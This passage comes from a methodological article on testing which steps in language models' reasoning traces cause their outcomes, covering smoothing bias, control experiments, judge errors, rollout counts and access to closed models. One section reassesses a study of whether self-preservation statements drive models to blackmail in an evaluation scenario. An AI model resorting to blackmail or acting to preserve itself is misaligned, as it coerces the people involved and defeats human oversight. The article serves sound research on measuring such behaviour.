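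The formula gives an infinite score if an outcome appears after a replacement but never when the original step stays, which can happen when the outcome is rare. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small constant to every count, which is called smoothing, but the choice of constant can change the score substantially. Suppose a model makes a threat in five of 100 rollouts without a step and in none of 100 with it. Adding 1 to every count gives a score of 0.06, while adding 0.01 gives 0.26.

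*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a related instability in its own KL measure. When a model's answers were nearly certain, large scores could partly reflect the difficulty of comparing two sharply peaked distributions. The paper's gradient-based measure varied more smoothly.

An experimenter can find the background level by shuffling the rollouts between the two conditions, keeping the group sizes the same, and recalculating the score many times. A real effect should stand out from these shuffled scores. Also reporting the change in success rate would avoid most of the bias.

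### Which controls are needed?

Even a precisely measured drop may have little to do with the branch's content. Each of these controls tests another explanation:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Remove a random step of similar length at a similar position | Any cut of this size would have the same effect |
| Replace the step with a paraphrase | The exact wording or the act of editing caused the change |
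| Remove an unrelated branch | Losing any whole branch does harm |
| Repeat the removal on several traces of the same problem | The effect is peculiar to one trace |
| Vary the similarity threshold | The result depends on which replacements count as different |
| Compare the judge's labels with people's | Labeling errors created or hid the effect |

The experimenter should compare the main removal with the control directly. Suppose that, with 100 rollouts per condition, the success rate is 50 percent with the full trace, 35 percent without the branch and 42 percent without a random passage. These results don't show that the branch matters more than the random passage, because the difference between 35 and 42 percent is well within the margin of error. This is true even though the drop from 50 to 35 percent is statistically significant and the drop from 50 to 42 percent isn't.

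Resampling can provide the paraphrase control without extra compute, using the restatements that the similarity filter normally discards. If rollouts with these restatements reach the same answers as rollouts with the original sentence, the exact wording probably didn't matter.

The filter also needs checking. Bogdan and colleagues and Macar and colleagues both set the threshold at the median similarity in their data. About half the pairs fall below the median by definition, so the filter will label about half the replacements "different" even if most of them are rewordings. Repeating the analysis at higher and lower thresholds, and reading some of the pairs near the cutoff, would show how much the results depend on it.

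When another language model judges the outcomes, its errors usually make real effects look smaller. If the judge mislabels 10 percent of responses at random, a fall from 50 to 40 percent looks like a fall from 50 to 42 percent, and detecting it takes about 600 rollouts per condition instead of 385. Errors that are more common in one condition are worse, because they can make an effect appear where none exists.

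### Do statements about survival drive blackmail?

Macar and colleagues claim that statements about self-preservation have a negligible effect on blackmail, and this claim is a useful test of these standards. The design covers four models, and starting only from traces that ended in blackmail would tend to exaggerate a sentence's effect rather than hide it.

The published scores for these statements, about 0.001 to 0.003, are surprisingly low. Comparing two sets of 100 rollouts across six response categories should give an average score of about 0.05 even when a statement has no effect, provided all six categories are reasonably common. The scores could be lower if nearly every rollout ended the same way or if the researchers combined rollouts before calculating them. For example, combining the rollouts for one statement from each of a model's 20 traces would give 2,000 rollouts on each side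 and an expected score of 0.0025 with no effect, within the published range. But combining traces could also hide effects that go in opposite directions.

The paper doesn't explain how the counts were pooled or smoothed, but its code is public, so other researchers can check. Until they do, the scores are hard to interpret as absolute measurements, although nothing about them suggests a large effect.

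The comparison with planning sentences is less secure. Plans are harder to eliminate than statements about survival, so the stricter measure may have fewer rollouts for them, which would raise their scores. If 10 rollouts remain after removing a plan and 80 after removing a statement about survival, the expected scores are 0.275 and 0.056 even when removal has no effect. This bias could explain part of the published difference, again depending on how the researchers combined the counts.

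GPT-4.1-mini labeled both the responses and the sentences, and the paper reports no agreement rate with human readers. The labeling instructions classify a plan that emphasizes survival as self-preservation, not planning, so it is less likely that the low scores result from putting such plans in another category.

The most convincing support comes from a second experiment, in which Macar and colleagues inserted statements about self-preservation into the reasoning. The blackmail rate barely changed, whether the statements came from the model itself or from elsewhere. The experiment measures the change in this rate, so it avoids the bias in KL divergence.

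Together, the experiments support only a claim about the average effect of such statements. They don't rule out a moderate effect from a particular sentence, since 100 rollouts per condition leave a margin of up to 14 points. The scenario also consists of a single prompt, and Macar and colleagues list reliance on specific prompts as a limitation.

A claim that something has no effect is easier to assess when it comes with an upper limit on the effect's size. *Computation, Not Memory* reports with 95 percent confidence that retaining reasoning has at most 7.6 percent of the effect of generating it. For a branch removal, narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points when rates are near 50 percent would take about 770 rollouts per condition.

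### Which models can researchers test?

Resampling requires the raw reasoning trace and a way to make the model continue from an edited version of it. Anyone with enough computing power can do this with a model whose weights are public. Bogdan, Macar, Du and their colleagues all used such models, so their results aren't direct evidence about closed models.

Outside researchers can remove a branch from a closed model's reasoning only if the developer's interface shows the full trace and accepts an edited one. A summary of the reasoning isn't enough, because the model doesn't continue from the summary. If the interface shows the full trace but doesn't accept edits, researchers can still compare complete runs that happen to contain a step with runs that don't. The developer's own staff can run the full experiment.

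Blocking attention and replacing activations require access to the network's internals. AttriCoT, from Wei and colleagues, needs only token probabilities, but the interface has to return them for a trace the researcher has edited.

When a model's weights are unavailable, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* suggests running an open model on the closed model's prompt, reasoning and answer. It describes the result as only a proxy for the closed model's computation, and the method still needs the original reasoning text. Continuations written by an open model are no substitute for the closed model's own, since Du and colleagues warn that the chance of success from a given point may not carry over between models.

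Compute limits the tests even for small open models. In their study of Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, Du and colleagues excluded the 19 percent of responses that ran longer than 600 steps. The longest traces, where models may have the most chances to recover from a removal, are therefore the least studied.

### How much evidence does each claim need?

The rollout counts below assume success rates near 50 percent, except where the claim is that the model almost never succeeds.

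| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Removing this step lowers success by about 10 points in this trace | About 385 rollouts per condition, with fresh rollouts if a search found the step |
| The step's content caused the drop | The same, plus a matched random removal and a paraphrase |
| This kind of step matters in general | Many traces and problems, with intervals calculated across problems |
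| The step has little or no effect | An interval that excludes any effect large enough to matter (about 770 rollouts per condition for a margin of five points) |
| The model almost never succeeds without the branch | About 300 failures and no successes with the branch's content absent throughout, and normal success after a matched removal |
| Every solution needs the branch | A proof or an exhaustive search, since no number of rollouts is enough |
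| The network uses a particular value from the step | A change to that value, in the text or the activations, that produces the predicted new answer |
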